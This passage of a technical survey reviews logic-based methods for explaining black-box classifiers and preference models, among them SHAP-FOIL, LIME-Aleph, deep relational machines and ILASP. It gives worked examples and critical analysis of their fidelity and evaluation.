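(The original is an if-then rule with the same limits.) On the heart data, with 13 features, a rule of this kind would have 13 conditions, whereas each of SHAP-FOIL's clauses has three. SHAP ranks the features, so a clause can include only the few that matter most. Martens and colleagues point out another problem with SVM+Prototypes. Its boxes can overlap or leave gaps, so a new example may get two conflicting answers or none. SHAP-FOIL avoids both outcomes by learning clauses for only one class and assigning everything they don't cover to the other.

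Glenn Fung and colleagues published a method in 2005 that works only on linear classifiers, so it couldn't explain any of the SVMs in the SHAP-FOIL experiment. Iter (2006) and Minerva (2007) work with any kernel because they use only the SVM's inputs and outputs. Iter gradually enlarges boxes in the input space, and Minerva combines this with sequential covering.

An even simpler approach is to run an ordinary rule learner on the SVM's predictions. Martens and colleagues argue that this also removes noise, because the SVM's labels separate overlapping classes cleanly along its boundary. The SVM can also label artificial examples, as the network does for TREPAN. Shakerin and Gupta object that an ordinary learner can still end in a local optimum on the new labels, but they propose using artificial examples in the same way as future work for SHAP-FOIL. They didn't run Aleph on the SVM's predictions,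 which would have tested whether SHAP and the support vectors improve on this simpler method.

The closest forerunner of SHAP-FOIL is SQRex-SVM, a modified sequential covering algorithm that extracts rules directly from the support vectors (Barakat and Bradley, 2007, *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*). It searches the features in order of how well they separate the classes, whereas SHAP-FOIL orders them by how much they influenced the model. Barakat and Bradley report that SQRex-SVM produced smaller rule sets and performed better on new data than other SVM extraction methods and direct rule learners. Comparing the two algorithms would have come close to isolating SHAP's contribution, but Shakerin and Gupta neither cite nor test SQRex-SVM.

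## LIME-Aleph and deep relational machines: local rules about relations

Every clause that LIME-FOLD, SHAP-FOLD and SHAP-FOIL learn describes values in the columns of a table, such as a patient's type 4 chest pain or a car's high safety. Some decisions depend on how the parts of an object relate to each other, such as whether one block stands on another or whether two groups of atoms in a molecule are connected. Two systems explain single decisions of this kind with first-order rules, in which variables stand for parts and literals can express relations between them. LIME-Aleph explains image classifiers, and the other system, by Aleph's developer Ashwin Srinivasan and two colleagues, explains neural networks trained on molecules.

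### What highlighting leaves out

To explain an image's classification, LIME makes perturbed copies of the image with some regions, called super-pixels, switched off, then highlights the regions that raised the classifier's output. Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, list three things that highlighting cannot express. Highlighting an eye doesn't show that it mattered because it was wide open. Highlighting also can't show that the absence of something mattered, such as a weapon that a person is not holding. And if a green block and a blue block are both highlighted, the viewer can't tell whether the classification depends only on both being present or also on the green one standing on the blue one.

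Besides being unable to display relations, LIME can fail to detect that a network depends on one. Suppose one network accepts every image with a green and a blue square, while another also requires the green square to be to the left of the blue one. LIME makes copies of an image with some regions switched off. If the green square is on the left in the original, both networks accept every copy that keeps both squares, since their order is unchanged, and reject every copy that loses either one. LIME therefore gives the same weights for both networks, however many copies it makes. The same applies to SHAP if its features are regions that are either present or absent. Telling the networks apart requires an image that contains both squares in the reverse order.

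### How LIME-Aleph works

LIME-Aleph makes such images by swapping regions. An early version comes from Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2018), in *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers with ILP*, who combined LIME with Aleph but defined the visual concepts by hand. The 2019 version extracts colours and positions from the image itself. It needs an image, a classifier, a number $k$ of regions to keep and a threshold $\theta$, and it works as follows:

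1. LIME scores all the regions, and the system keeps the $k$ regions with the highest weights.
2. The system writes facts about the colour of each region and about every spatial relation that holds between two of them.
3. For each relation, it swaps the two regions in the image and updates all the relations that the swap affects.
4. The classifier scores the new image. If the score reaches $\theta$, the image becomes a positive example, and otherwise a negative one. The original image is always a positive example.
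5. Aleph learns a rule from these examples.

Rabold and colleagues tested this on artificial images of 32 by 32 pixels, with coloured squares on a red background in an 8 by 8 grid. The black box was a small convolutional network, the standard type for images, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They left out the usual pooling layers, which discard information about position. For each concept they generated balanced sets of 7,000 training, 2,000 validation and 1,000 test images.

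In the first experiment, the concept was a green square to the left of a blue one, and the network classified 93.5 per cent of the validation images correctly. With $k = 3$ and $\theta = 0.8$, LIME-Aleph produced three positive and four negative examples from one image. Aleph learned a single rule, which requires a green square to the left of a blue square and classifies all seven correctly. From another image it learned a rule with a different structure but the same meaning, again without errors.

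These are promising results on a very small sample. Every relation has an inverse that leads to the same swap, since `left_of(a,b)` and `right_of(b,a)` both exchange a and b, so the six perturbed examples probably include only three different images. Rabold and colleagues also measured accuracy on the examples from which Aleph learned and did not test the rule on new arrangements of the squares. This accuracy measures fidelity, since the network supplied the labels. The high threshold also means that an image the network scores at 0.7 counts as a negative example, although that score favours accepting it.

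### From a tower to a rule

The second experiment used a more complex concept, a tower with a blue square as its foundation, a cyan or green square directly on it, and the remaining square directly on top. The network classified 98.7 per cent of the validation images correctly and gave the example image a score of 0.95.

With $k = 3$, LIME-Aleph turned this image into five positive and six negative examples. Rabold and colleagues give only these totals, but the algorithm makes it possible to work out where they came from. Suppose the tower is blue, cyan and green from bottom to top, and call the squares b1, b2 and b3. The facts for the original image, e1, then include:

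```
contains(b1,e1).   has_color(b1,blue).
contains(b2,e1).   has_color(b2,cyan).
contains(b3,e1).   has_color(b3,green).
on(b2,b1).         on(b3,b2).
top_of(b2,b1).     top_of(b3,b2).     top_of(b3,b1).
```

Here `on` means directly above and `top_of` means anywhere above. The inverses, `under` and `bottom_of`, add five more facts, so there are ten relations and ten swaps. They lead to only three new images:

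| Image | Bottom | Middle | Top | Examples | Tower? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | blue | cyan | green | 1 | yes |
| b2 and b3 swapped | blue | green | cyan | 4 | yes |
| b1 and b2 swapped | cyan | blue | green | 4 | no |
| b1 and b3 swapped | green | cyan | blue | 2 | no |

If the network classifies all four images correctly, this gives exactly the reported five positives and six negatives.

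According to Rabold and colleagues, the learned rule expresses that the cyan square cannot be the foundation. In the notation above, a rule with this meaning would be:

```
tower(A) :- contains(B,A), has_color(B,cyan), on(B,C).
```

The rule covers all five positives but also the two examples in the last row, where the cyan square stands on the green one. It is therefore right on 9 of the 11 examples, which matches the 81.8 per cent accuracy that Rabold and colleagues report. With green in the middle and cyan on top, the same rule would have been right on only 7.

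When Rabold and colleagues raised $k$ to 4, which added a piece of background, Aleph learned that a cyan square has to be above a blue one. That rule would also have classified all eleven of the earlier examples correctly, so it is unclear why Aleph learned the weaker one from them. Even the better rule is too general, as Rabold and colleagues acknowledge. It accepts a stack with green at the bottom, blue in the middle and cyan on top, which isn't a tower. LIME-Aleph never shows the network this stack, because it is two swaps away from the original and the system makes only one swap per example.

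The relations available were sufficient for an exact rule. Among images with these three squares, it is enough to require that one square stands directly on the blue one and another directly on that:

```
tower(A) :- contains(B,A), has_color(B,blue), on(C,B), on(D,C).
```

Rabold and colleagues propose showing the rule together with LIME's highlighting. In their example, LIME highlights the three squares, and a line labelled `on` connects the cyan square to the one below it. The researchers had not yet tested whether this helps people.

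### Photographs and labels by hand

The grid makes swapping easy because all regions have the same shape. In a photograph, regions follow the outlines of objects, and a fish's eye doesn't fit into the gap left by its tail. *Enriching LIME with Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, 2023), a master's thesis completed in 2018, therefore uses a variant for photographs that switches regions off, as LIME does. A region that is off contributes no facts, and a relation is included only if both of its regions are on.

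The black box was Inception V3, a network that distinguishes about 1,000 kinds of object. Rabold explained its classification of one photograph of a goldfish and one of a school bus. A copy of a photograph counted as positive if the network still gave the class a score of at least 0.25. The system automatically recorded each region's name, average colour and size. In some runs it also recorded which regions were to the left of or above others, and in two runs a person added labels such as "eye" and "striped".

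| Photograph | Facts available | Copies | Rules | Agreement with the network | Copies the network accepts | Rules with a spatial relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goldfish | automatic, no positions | 200 | 6 | 95% | 93% | – |
| school bus | automatic, no positions | 200 | 11 | 97.5% | 88% | – |
| goldfish | automatic, with positions | 100 | 5 | 96% | 91% | 1 |
| goldfish | automatic and manual | 200 | 8 | 94.5% | 91% | 0 |
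| school bus | automatic and manual | 200 | 9 | 96% | 88% | 1 |

The agreement is high partly because the network accepts most of the copies. A rule that accepted every copy would agree with it on 88 to 93 per cent of them. On the first goldfish run, the learned rules reject only 4 of the 14 copies that the network rejects. On the school bus, they reject 19 of 24. As in the block experiments, Rabold measured agreement on the copies used for learning.

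The manual labels made some rules much easier to read. One rule for the goldfish requires only that the eye is visible. It covers 105 of the 182 accepted copies and none of the rejected ones. Without such labels, many rules for the bus refer to regions by number, so a reader has to look up what region 42 shows.

Relations appear in only two of the 22 rules that could have used them. One is from the goldfish run with positions. With new names and the conditions in a different order, it reads:

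```
goldfish(Img) :- contains(Img,P), contains(Img,Q),
                 left_of(Q,P), has_color(P,chocolate).
```

The rule requires a chocolate-coloured region and another region to its left. Rabold suggests that names and labels already gave Aleph enough information, and notes that the manual relations were sparse. A more basic reason to expect few relations is that switching regions off never reverses their order, so `left_of(Q,P)` is true of a copy whenever both regions are visible. The copies therefore provide evidence only that the presence of the regions matters, though the rule may make their position seem to matter too. The 2019 version fixes this by swapping regions, but swapping works only where the regions are interchangeable.

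The versions also weight examples differently. The 2018 paper follows LIME's idea of a local explanation and weights each copy by $1/(1+d)^2$, where $d$ is its distance from the original, so a copy at distance 3 counts for a sixteenth as much as the original. Rabold's thesis instead gives more weight to copies with more regions switched off. If the network still recognises a goldfish from a few regions, those regions are probably important. However, the rules then describe the network's behaviour on heavily altered images more than on images close to the photograph.

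All the versions depend on choices made by hand. In the thesis, a person clicks on regions in a web page, enters labels and draws relations such as "whiter", which hold in one direction unless the person also enters the reverse. The 2019 version needs no labelling, but someone still has to choose the colour names, the six spatial relations and the size of the grid cells. Rabold and colleagues set $k$ to 3 in the first experiment because they knew the images contained two squares. If the network relied on a relation missing from the list, Aleph could not express it.

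### Deep relational machines

A deep relational machine is a neural network with several hidden layers whose inputs are yes-or-no features defined by logical rules. Huma Lodhi introduced the term in 2013. *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information* (Srinivasan, Vig and Bain, 2018) describes one such feature, which is true if a molecule contains a seven-membered ring connected to a lactone ring. Background knowledge defines the two kinds of ring, so the network doesn't have to learn them from a few hundred molecules.

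Srinivasan and colleagues illustrate the features with a well-known puzzle in which a learner has to distinguish eastbound from westbound trains by their cars. Two possible features, with new names, are:

```
short_car(X)  :- has_car(X,Y), short(Y).
closed_car(X) :- has_car(X,Y), closed(Y).
```

Each input of the network is 1 if its rule holds for the train and 0 otherwise. Srinivasan and colleagues generate the rules at random. They pick a training example, construct its bottom clause as Aleph does, and draw a random subset of the clause's literals. They keep the resulting rule unless it duplicates an earlier one. After at most 10,000 draws, the networks have between about 2,000 and 7,000 inputs.

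An explanation is a clause that uses these features as its conditions, for instance `east(X) :- short_car(X), closed_car(X)`. This limits how it can express relations. Srinivasan and colleagues present the clause as a way of rewriting

```
east(X) :- has_car(X,Y), short(Y), closed(Y).
```

but the two aren't equivalent. A train with a short open car and a long closed car satisfies the version with two features, while the original needs a single car that is both short and closed. Each feature has its own variable Y, and the explanation can't connect them. In the same way, an explanation can state that two rings are connected only if one of the randomly drawn features already contains that connection. If the network has separate inputs for the two rings, the explanation can only state that both are present.

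### Searching for a local rule

To explain the network's decision on a molecule $a$, the method first collects similar molecules from the training data. The neighbourhood contains every training molecule $b$ for which

$$\text{dist}(FV(a),\,FV(b)) \le \epsilon$$

where $FV$ is the list of zeros and ones that the network receives, and the distance is the number of positions in which two lists differ. Srinivasan and colleagues use limits of 5 and 10. The network then classifies each neighbour. Those with the same predicted class as $a$ become positive examples, and the others become negative ones. LIME and LIME-Aleph construct artificial variants, but these neighbours are all real molecules.

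The candidate conditions are the features that are true of $a$, called its active features. Any non-empty set of them gives a clause that covers $a$, and the method looks for the clause with the highest fidelity over the neighbours. One of the carcinogenesis examples has 397 active features, which give about $10^{119}$ possible clauses. The method therefore uses a beam search that keeps only the five best candidates at each step.

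With few neighbours, many clauses fit equally well. Suppose a molecule has 397 active features and three neighbours, each differing from it in at most five features. Together, the neighbours can lack at most 15 of its active features, so at least 382 are present in all three. If the network puts all four molecules in the same class, each of these shared features is by itself an explanation with perfect fidelity, so fidelity can't be used to choose between them.

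### Relevance from an expert

Srinivasan and colleagues break such ties with a ranking from the chemistry expert R. D. King, who had noticed that learned hypotheses often "seem to mix apples and oranges together". For the carcinogenesis data, King put atoms and bonds at level 1, functional groups and rings at level 2, known warning signs for carcinogens at level 3 and the results of genetic tests at level 4.

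Each feature receives an interval from the level of its least relevant predicate to that of its most relevant one. For a feature that combines a ring with a test result, the interval is [2,4]. A clause's interval runs from the lowest to the highest level among its features. The method ranks clauses by fidelity first and uses relevance only to compare clauses with the same fidelity. Srinivasan and colleagues call this "Bayes-like", with fidelity acting as the likelihood and relevance as the prior. The method doesn't use actual probabilities, because King ranked the predicates without assigning numbers to the differences.

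The method can also divide a clause into groups of conditions and give each group its own interval. The fullest example explains why a network with 2,196 inputs classified a compound as positive in the carcinogenesis data. With renumbered features and some names written out, the explanation is:

```
positive(X) :- f1(X), f2(X), f3(X), f4(X), f5(X).
f1(X) :- atom(X,Y,hydrogen,3,Z), Z >= 0.115.
f2(X) :- atom(X,Y,carbon,22,Z), Z >= -0.111,
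         atom(X,W,carbon,22,Z).
f3(X) :- non_aromatic_hetero_6_ring(X,U),
         has_property(X,ames,positive).
f4(X) :- has_property(X,salmonella,negative),
         has_property(X,mouse_lymph,positive).
f5(X) :- has_property(X,cytogen_ca,negative),
         has_property(X,mouse_lymph,positive),
         has_property(X,cytogen_sequence,negative).
```

The compound contains a hydrogen atom and a carbon atom of certain types with at least the stated charges, and a six-membered ring of a certain kind. It also has the listed laboratory test results. The clause agrees with the network on every neighbour, and its relevance interval is [1,4]. Putting f4 and f5, which use only test results, in their own group gives the intervals [4,4] and [1,4], which rank higher. The expert correctly identified the compound's class from the explanation, although this is a single case.

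This grouping changes the explanation's layout but not its conditions. The ranking also fails to penalize conditions of low relevance once they are in a separate group. One set of intervals ranks at least as high as another if, for every interval in the other set, it contains one that is at least as high at both ends, so {[1,1],[4,4]} ties with {[4,4]}.

The example also contains very little relational information. Its rules can refer to "some atom" or "some ring" without naming a fixed column, which is useful for molecules of different sizes, but they don't describe how the parts are connected. Only f2 mentions two atoms, and W can be the same atom as Y, so the last literal of f2 adds no restriction. No condition connects the ring to anything else in the molecule.

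### Results on seven datasets

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets from earlier ILP research. Three concern the toxicity of molecules. One covers whether they cause mutations, another covers whether they cause cancer, and the third is called DssTox. The other four (amine, choline, scop and toxic) compare drugs for Alzheimer's disease. The table gives results from the 2018 preprint, with ten-fold cross-validation and a distance limit of 5. The last column shows the share of explanations for which the expert's ranking made a difference.

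| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Neighbours, average | Conditions, average | Local fidelity | Relevance made a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mutagenesis | 0.91 | 5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| carcinogenesis | 0.68 | 3 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| DssTox | 0.70 | 19 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| amine | 0.89 | 9 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| choline | 0.81 | 14 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| scop | 0.82 | 8 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
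| toxic | 0.93 | 12 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.24 |

The preprint calls the networks' accuracy state of the art, while the journal version, Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2019), calls it only comparable to the best ILP results. In the carcinogenesis row, the network is right about only 68 per cent of the compounds, but the explanations match its answers 99 per cent of the time, so they also match nearly all of its wrong answers.

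The fidelity of 0.99 is also less impressive because each explanation has to match the network on only about three neighbours, the same ones used to guide the search. If all the neighbours belong to one class, a single shared feature is enough, and Srinivasan and colleagues don't report how often this happens. Fidelity is lowest on DssTox, which has the most neighbours. On the mutagenesis data, raising the distance limit to 10 increases the average number of neighbours from 5 to 20 and lowers fidelity from 0.99 to 0.96, which is still high.

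King's ranking has the largest effect on the mutagenesis and carcinogenesis data, where it has the most levels. It has no effect on DssTox because all its predicates are at the same level. With a distance limit of 5, grouped explanations almost never occur, so the ranking mostly matters for choosing between clauses that fit equally well.

In the later paper *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors* (2024), Srinivasan and colleagues build networks whose structure records how complex features are composed of simpler ones. They use these networks to explain other models that have no built-in explanations, and report evidence from synthetic data that the method can identify appropriate explanations.

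### Relations, relevance and the model

LIME-Aleph and the method for deep relational machines use "relevance" to mean different things. LIME calculates its weights from the network's outputs, whereas King's levels reflect what a chemist considers sensible and would be the same for any network trained on the data. Suppose a network classifies a compound as carcinogenic because of the charge on a hydrogen atom, but the compound and its three neighbours also share a positive genetic test. Both conditions have perfect fidelity, and the ranking selects the test. The chemist gets a more convincing explanation that is wrong about what the network used.

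Srinivasan and colleagues recognise that their explanations aren't causal. They write that causal explanations would require the network's predictions for altered compounds, and they don't know how well the network would predict for compounds unlike those in its training data. LIME-Aleph's swaps test a classifier on altered inputs in this way. They work well for coloured squares because a swapped image looks like any other image from the same generator, but a molecule with two groups exchanged might not be chemically possible.

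The two systems also differ in where their vocabulary comes from. A deep relational machine's explanation uses the network's own input features, so every condition corresponds to something the network receives. The blocksworld network receives only pixels, and Rabold and colleagues chose the terms "cyan" and "on". A rule in these terms can match the network's answers on a handful of images even if the network computes something else. However, Aleph can combine these terms freely and connect them with shared variables, whereas a deep relational machine's explanation can only use connections already present in its features.

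Neither system produces a theory of the whole model, because each rule explains only one image or one molecule. LIME-FOLD, by contrast, combines many local explanations into one program. The blocksworld rules look general because they contain variables, and the rule about green and blue squares does match the whole concept, but the tower rules don't.

One relational rule can replace many plain clauses over a table. Suppose a table has a feature for every combination of grid cell and colour. To express that a cyan square stands directly on a blue one, plain clauses over this table have to list every pair of vertically adjacent cells. Each of the grid's eight columns has seven such pairs, so this takes 56 clauses, where a first-order learner needs one. Adding a feature for "cyan on blue" would also work, but only if someone thinks of that relation beforehand or a random feature generator produces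 it.

There is some evidence that people notice the difference between relational and non-relational explanations. *Fine-Grained Explanations Using Markov Logic* (2019) explains models made of weighted logical formulas and tests the explanations on Yelp reviews. User studies found them richer than those from non-relational methods such as LIME. Because the models are themselves logical, the result may not apply to rules learned from a neural network's outputs.

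## ILASP: approximating preference models without feature importance

Since 2020, Fabio D'Asaro, Daniele Fossemò and colleagues have explained black-box models without LIME, SHAP or an expert's ranking of the features. In their purely pedagogical approach, an ILP system called ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) learns from chosen inputs and the model's outputs for them.

The black boxes in this work predict preferences. Given a pair of items, such as two recipes, they output which one a particular person prefers, or that the answer is uncertain. A theory that explains such a model has to rank items, and ILASP can learn a kind of rule designed for ranking.

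### Weak constraints

An answer set program can have several solutions, called answer sets. A weak constraint penalizes some of them but doesn't rule any out. In the work on recipes, each recipe has one answer set, which contains the facts about it, so the penalties rank the recipes.

The two constraints below belong to a theory of five printed by Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Inductive Logic Programming to globally approximate Neural Networks for preference learning*:

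```
:~ value(meat,V).      [V@2, V]
:~ value(prepTime,V).  [-V@1, V]
```

The condition comes first, and the brackets contain the penalty and its priority level. (The last V only keeps separate penalties apart.) The first constraint gives each recipe a penalty equal to its meat value, at level 2. The second has a negative penalty, so it rewards a long preparation time, at level 1. With invented values for three recipes, the costs are:

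| Recipe | Meat | Preparation time | Cost at level 2 | Cost at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vegetable soup | 0 | 40 | 0 | −40 |
| tomato salad | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| beef stew | 5 | 180 | 5 | −180 |

The highest level counts first, and lower levels only break ties. The soup and the salad therefore both beat the stew, and the soup beats the salad because it takes longer. If two recipes have the same cost at every level, they are tied.

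Reading a theory correctly depends on knowing the order of its levels. If level 1 counted first, the stew would come top. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026), the group's latest paper, wrongly states in one passage that level 1 comes first. Another passage gives the correct order, which ILASP's manual also uses.

### Learning from ordered pairs

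Positive and negative examples can't teach a system weak constraints, because they only specify what should or should not be an answer set. Law, Russo and Broda (2015) therefore used ordered pairs in *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming*, for instance to learn which interview timetables an academic prefers.

The ILASP manual page *Ordering Examples* illustrates this with a traveller who chooses between journeys. Each journey is a list of facts about its legs, and an ordering example marks one journey as better than another or the two as equally good. ILASP learns three weak constraints from several such examples. In order of priority, they are to avoid walking through high-crime areas, to take few buses, and to walk a short distance. Two journeys of two bus legs each tie under these constraints, although one covers a distance of 3,400 and the other 4,000, because the third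 constraint counts only walking distance.

The manual distinguishes brave orderings, which must hold for at least one pair of answer sets, from cautious orderings, which must hold for every pair. The two are equivalent here because each item has only one answer set.

The user specifies which conditions, penalties and levels a theory may contain. According to *The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020), ILASP then searches for an optimal program, meaning one with the fewest literals. When the examples may contain errors, ILASP minimises the number of literals plus a weight for each ordering that the theory gets wrong. In the experiments on whole models below, each wrong pair has a weight of 1, so another one-literal constraint is worth adding only if it reduces the number of wrong pairs by at least two.

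ILASP compares whole theories, so a bad early choice can't trap it in a local optimum, as can happen with FOLD and SHAP-FOLD, but its search is much larger.

### From support vector machines to recipes

D'Asaro, Spezialetti and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Inductive Logic Programming Approach for Explaining Black-Box Preference Learning Systems*, used ILASP to explain SVMs both locally and globally. The 2022 paper covered neural networks and a new food dataset, but gave only global explanations. The extended study of April 2026 added local explanations, formal definitions and a comparison with users' stated preferences.

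The dataset contains 100 popular recipes from the Italian website GialloZafferano. The recipes use 277 ingredients, which the researchers grouped into 36 classes and then into 12 meta-classes. Spaghetti, for example, belongs to the class "dry pasta" and the meta-class "pasta". Each recipe has a category (such as starter or first course), a cost, a difficulty, a preparation time and values for cooking methods such as boiling and stewing.

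Each of the 54 users ranked 21 recipes, which gives $21 \times 20 / 2 = 210$ labelled pairs per user. The survey tool could sort only ten items at a time, so each user sorted three overlapping lists of ten. If a user put $a$ above $b$ in one list and $b$ above $c$ in another, the researchers inferred that the user preferred $a$ to $c$. They labelled a pair "uncertain" if the lists conflicted or if no order could be inferred. On average, 17.4 per cent of a user's pairs, or about 37, were labelled uncertain.

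Most of the "uncertain" labels probably reflect missing information rather than indifference. The three lists contain 126 different pairs, and only nine appear in two lists, so a user could directly contradict themselves on at most nine pairs. The other 28 or so uncertain pairs must be ones the user never compared directly. A theory can express "uncertain" only as an exact tie, which represents indifference, not missing information.

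The researchers trained a separate neural network for each user, with an average accuracy of 82.7 per cent, compared with 76.5 per cent for SVMs on the same task. The networks take all 36 ingredient classes as input, but ILASP gets only the 12 meta-classes, to save time. If a network has learned that someone likes chicken but not pork, ILASP can't reproduce this, because both belong to the meta-class "meat".

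### A definition of explanation

Fossemò and colleagues define an explanation in two steps. Let $f$ be the black box, $A$ a region of its inputs, and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of theories that the learner can produce. Let $L(T,f,A)$ be the error that theory $T$ makes when it imitates $f$ on $A$. The theory is an approximation of $f$ on $A$ if

$$L(T,f,A) \le \inf_{T' \in \mathcal{T}} L(T',f,A) + \varepsilon$$

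so its error may exceed the lowest achievable error by at most $\varepsilon$. It is an explanation if, in addition, its complexity $\Omega(T)$, such as the number of constraints, is at most a fixed limit $\kappa$.

The choice of region determines whether the explanation is local or global. For a global explanation, $A$ contains all the inputs on which people intend to use the model. For a local explanation of one input $x^*$, it is the ball

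$$B_r(x^*) = \{x : d(x,x^*) \le r\}$$

which contains every input within distance $r$ of $x^*$. The same learner can therefore produce both kinds, and only the choice of questions for the model changes.

The definition sets no minimum for fidelity. If the best possible theory disagrees with the network on 40 per cent of the pairs and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, a theory that disagrees on 42 per cent counts as an approximation, and also as an explanation if it is short enough. Fossemò and colleagues informally describe explanations as having high fidelity, but the inequality only compares a theory with others of its kind, so readers still need the fidelity itself to judge how good an explanation is.

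### Running time and principal components

The number of possible theories grows quickly with the number of features and constraints. With 20 features, each of which can raise or lower the cost at one of five levels, there are 200 possible one-literal constraints and about 2.5 billion sets of five. With a limit of four constraints, there are about 65 million sets, and with five constraints but only ten features, about 75 million. Fossemò and colleagues found that ILASP's running time grew exponentially with both the number of training pairs and the permitted number of constraints, even though it doesn't test every set individually. FastLAS, a faster relative of ILASP, can't yet learn weak constraints from ordering examples.

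Their remedy is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original features with new ones called components. Each component is a weighted sum of the original features, and the first few capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. Fossemò and colleagues use it in two ways:

- Indirect PCA keeps only the original features that have unusually large weights in the first few components. With eight components, 15 of 48 features remain.
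- Direct PCA gives ILASP the components themselves as features. Afterwards, the researchers translate each component in the learned theory back into the original features with the largest weights.

Theories from indirect PCA are easy to read because they use features such as meat or boiling. Direct PCA produces constraints such as `:~ value(pc0,V).[V@1,V]`, where `pc0` combines all the features. Translating `pc0` back into features leaves out those with small weights, although they still affect the ranking. The fidelity figures for direct PCA therefore apply to the theory written with components, while the user reads a simplified version.

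### One theory in words

Fossemò and colleagues give the following as a typical theory for a whole network, here with the highest priority first:

```
:~ value(dairies,V), category(3).  [V@5, V]
:~ value(stewing,V).               [V@4, V]
:~ value(difficulty,V).            [-V@3, V]
:~ value(meat,V).                  [-V@2, V]
:~ value(vegetables,V).            [-V@1, V]
```

Category 3 means first courses, so the network ranks first courses lower the more dairy they contain. It breaks ties between recipes in favour of less stewing, then greater difficulty, then more meat and finally more vegetables.

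This translation is clear but easy to misread. All recipes that aren't first courses have a penalty of zero at the top level, so a pasta dish with a little cheese ranks below every starter, even one that is mostly cheese. Few people would guess this from the phrase "dislikes dairy in first courses", and the network may not rank recipes this way either.

### Global results

For each user, the researchers drew random pairs of recipes, labelled them with the network's predictions and ran ILASP on them to learn a theory. They then compared the theory's predictions with the network's on 105 other pairs. The table gives averages for the ten users whose networks were most accurate and leaves out the other 44. It includes two of the several PCA variants that the researchers tried.

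| Training pairs | Features | Fidelity | Constraints | Time (seconds) | Ground-truth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | all | 66.6% | 3.5 | 72 | 58.8% |
| 45 | indirect PCA, 8 components | 68.2% | 3.8 | 64 | 71.0% |
| 45 | direct PCA, 10 components | 70.2% | 1.6 | 4.5 | 57.6% |
| 105 | all | 71.6% | 5.0 | 6,102 | 57.9% |
| 105 | indirect PCA, 8 components | 73.7% | 4.9 | 971 | 61.0% |
| 105 | direct PCA, 10 components | 72.4% | 1.6 | 13 | 57.2% |
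| 190 | all | 65.0% | 5.0 | 22,211 | 65.8% |
| 190 | indirect PCA, 8 components | 65.8% | 5.0 | 6,802 | 63.6% |
| 190 | direct PCA, 10 components | 69.3% | 1.8 | 25 | 59.5% |

PCA most clearly reduces running time. With 190 pairs and all features, ILASP needs more than six hours per user. Indirect PCA reduces this to less than two hours, and direct PCA to 25 seconds. PCA also raises fidelity in every comparison in the table, but often by only one or two points. Gains that small may be due to chance, given 105 test pairs for each of ten users.

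Fossemò and colleagues conclude from a fidelity of about 70 per cent that ILASP can make the network transparent, which seems generous. The best theories in the table, with a fidelity of 73.7 per cent, have an average recall of only 47 per cent. If this is the average over the three possible answers, the two figures are consistent only if the networks gave one answer to more than half of the pairs. Always giving that answer would then achieve a fidelity above 50 per cent, a baseline the paper doesn't report.

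Ties are part of the problem. In 2022, Fossemò and colleagues had already found that ILASP is poor at reproducing "uncertain". A strict preference only needs the costs to differ at one level, but a tie needs them to be equal at every level. Equal costs were easy to get for the two bus journeys, but they are rare for recipes with many different numeric values.

Fidelity fell when the number of training pairs rose from 105 to 190. Fossemò and colleagues found that the set of 105 happened to resemble the networks' own training data more closely, and suggest that the networks' outputs are less consistent on unfamiliar pairs. That is possible, but one random draw of each size isn't enough to show how the number of pairs affects fidelity.

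They also ran ILASP directly on the users' answers, without a network. With indirect PCA, the theories predicted 77.5 per cent of the held-out answers correctly, but learning took an average of 43 hours per user. Direct PCA with 20 components took about a minute and reached 72.4 per cent. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the users' answers involve only pairs from the 21 recipes that each user ranked, while the pairs in the table can involve any of the 100.

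### The ground-truth score

The last column of the table compares the learned theory with the user's stated tastes. In the survey, users rated ingredients and cooking methods from 1 to 10. For each feature in a learned theory, the researchers write a new constraint based on the user's rating. They then count how often the theory made of these constraints gives the same answer as the learned one.

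A rating $r$ of 5 or more becomes a reward at level $r-4$, and a lower rating becomes a penalty at level $5-r$. Suppose ILASP's theory only penalises browning. If the user rated browning 3, the new theory also penalises it, and the two theories agree on every pair of recipes. If the user rated it 7, the new theory rewards it, so the theories disagree whenever the recipes differ in browning.

The conversion oddly counts a neutral rating of 5 as a mild liking. It also turns a rating of 10 into level 6, although the researchers intended only five levels. A rating of 1 becomes level 4, so the strongest likes outrank the strongest dislikes. The score ignores anything the user cares about that the learned theory leaves out.

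Indirect PCA improves this score with 45 and 105 training pairs but not with 190. Fossemò and colleagues see the improvement as a sign that the theories capture the network's main criteria. But the score measures agreement with the user rather than the network, so reproducing the network's errors lowers a theory's score.

### Local results

For a local explanation, the researchers start from one pair of recipes and add random noise to the features of both. They label the altered pairs with the network's answers, learn a theory from them and test it on the original pair. The noise's standard deviation, $\sigma$, determines how far the altered pairs lie from the original. They repeat this for 100 pairs per user. The results below are for 105 altered pairs and indirect PCA with eight components.

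| Noise ($\sigma$) | Fidelity | Constraints | Time per explanation (seconds) | Ground-truth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 2.57 | 960 | 62.0% |
| 0.1 | 86.1% | 1.43 | 192 | 64.1% |
| 0.01 | 96.8% | 1.06 | 4.5 | 58.8% |
| 0.001 | 98.1% | 1.00 | 3.9 | 58.1% |

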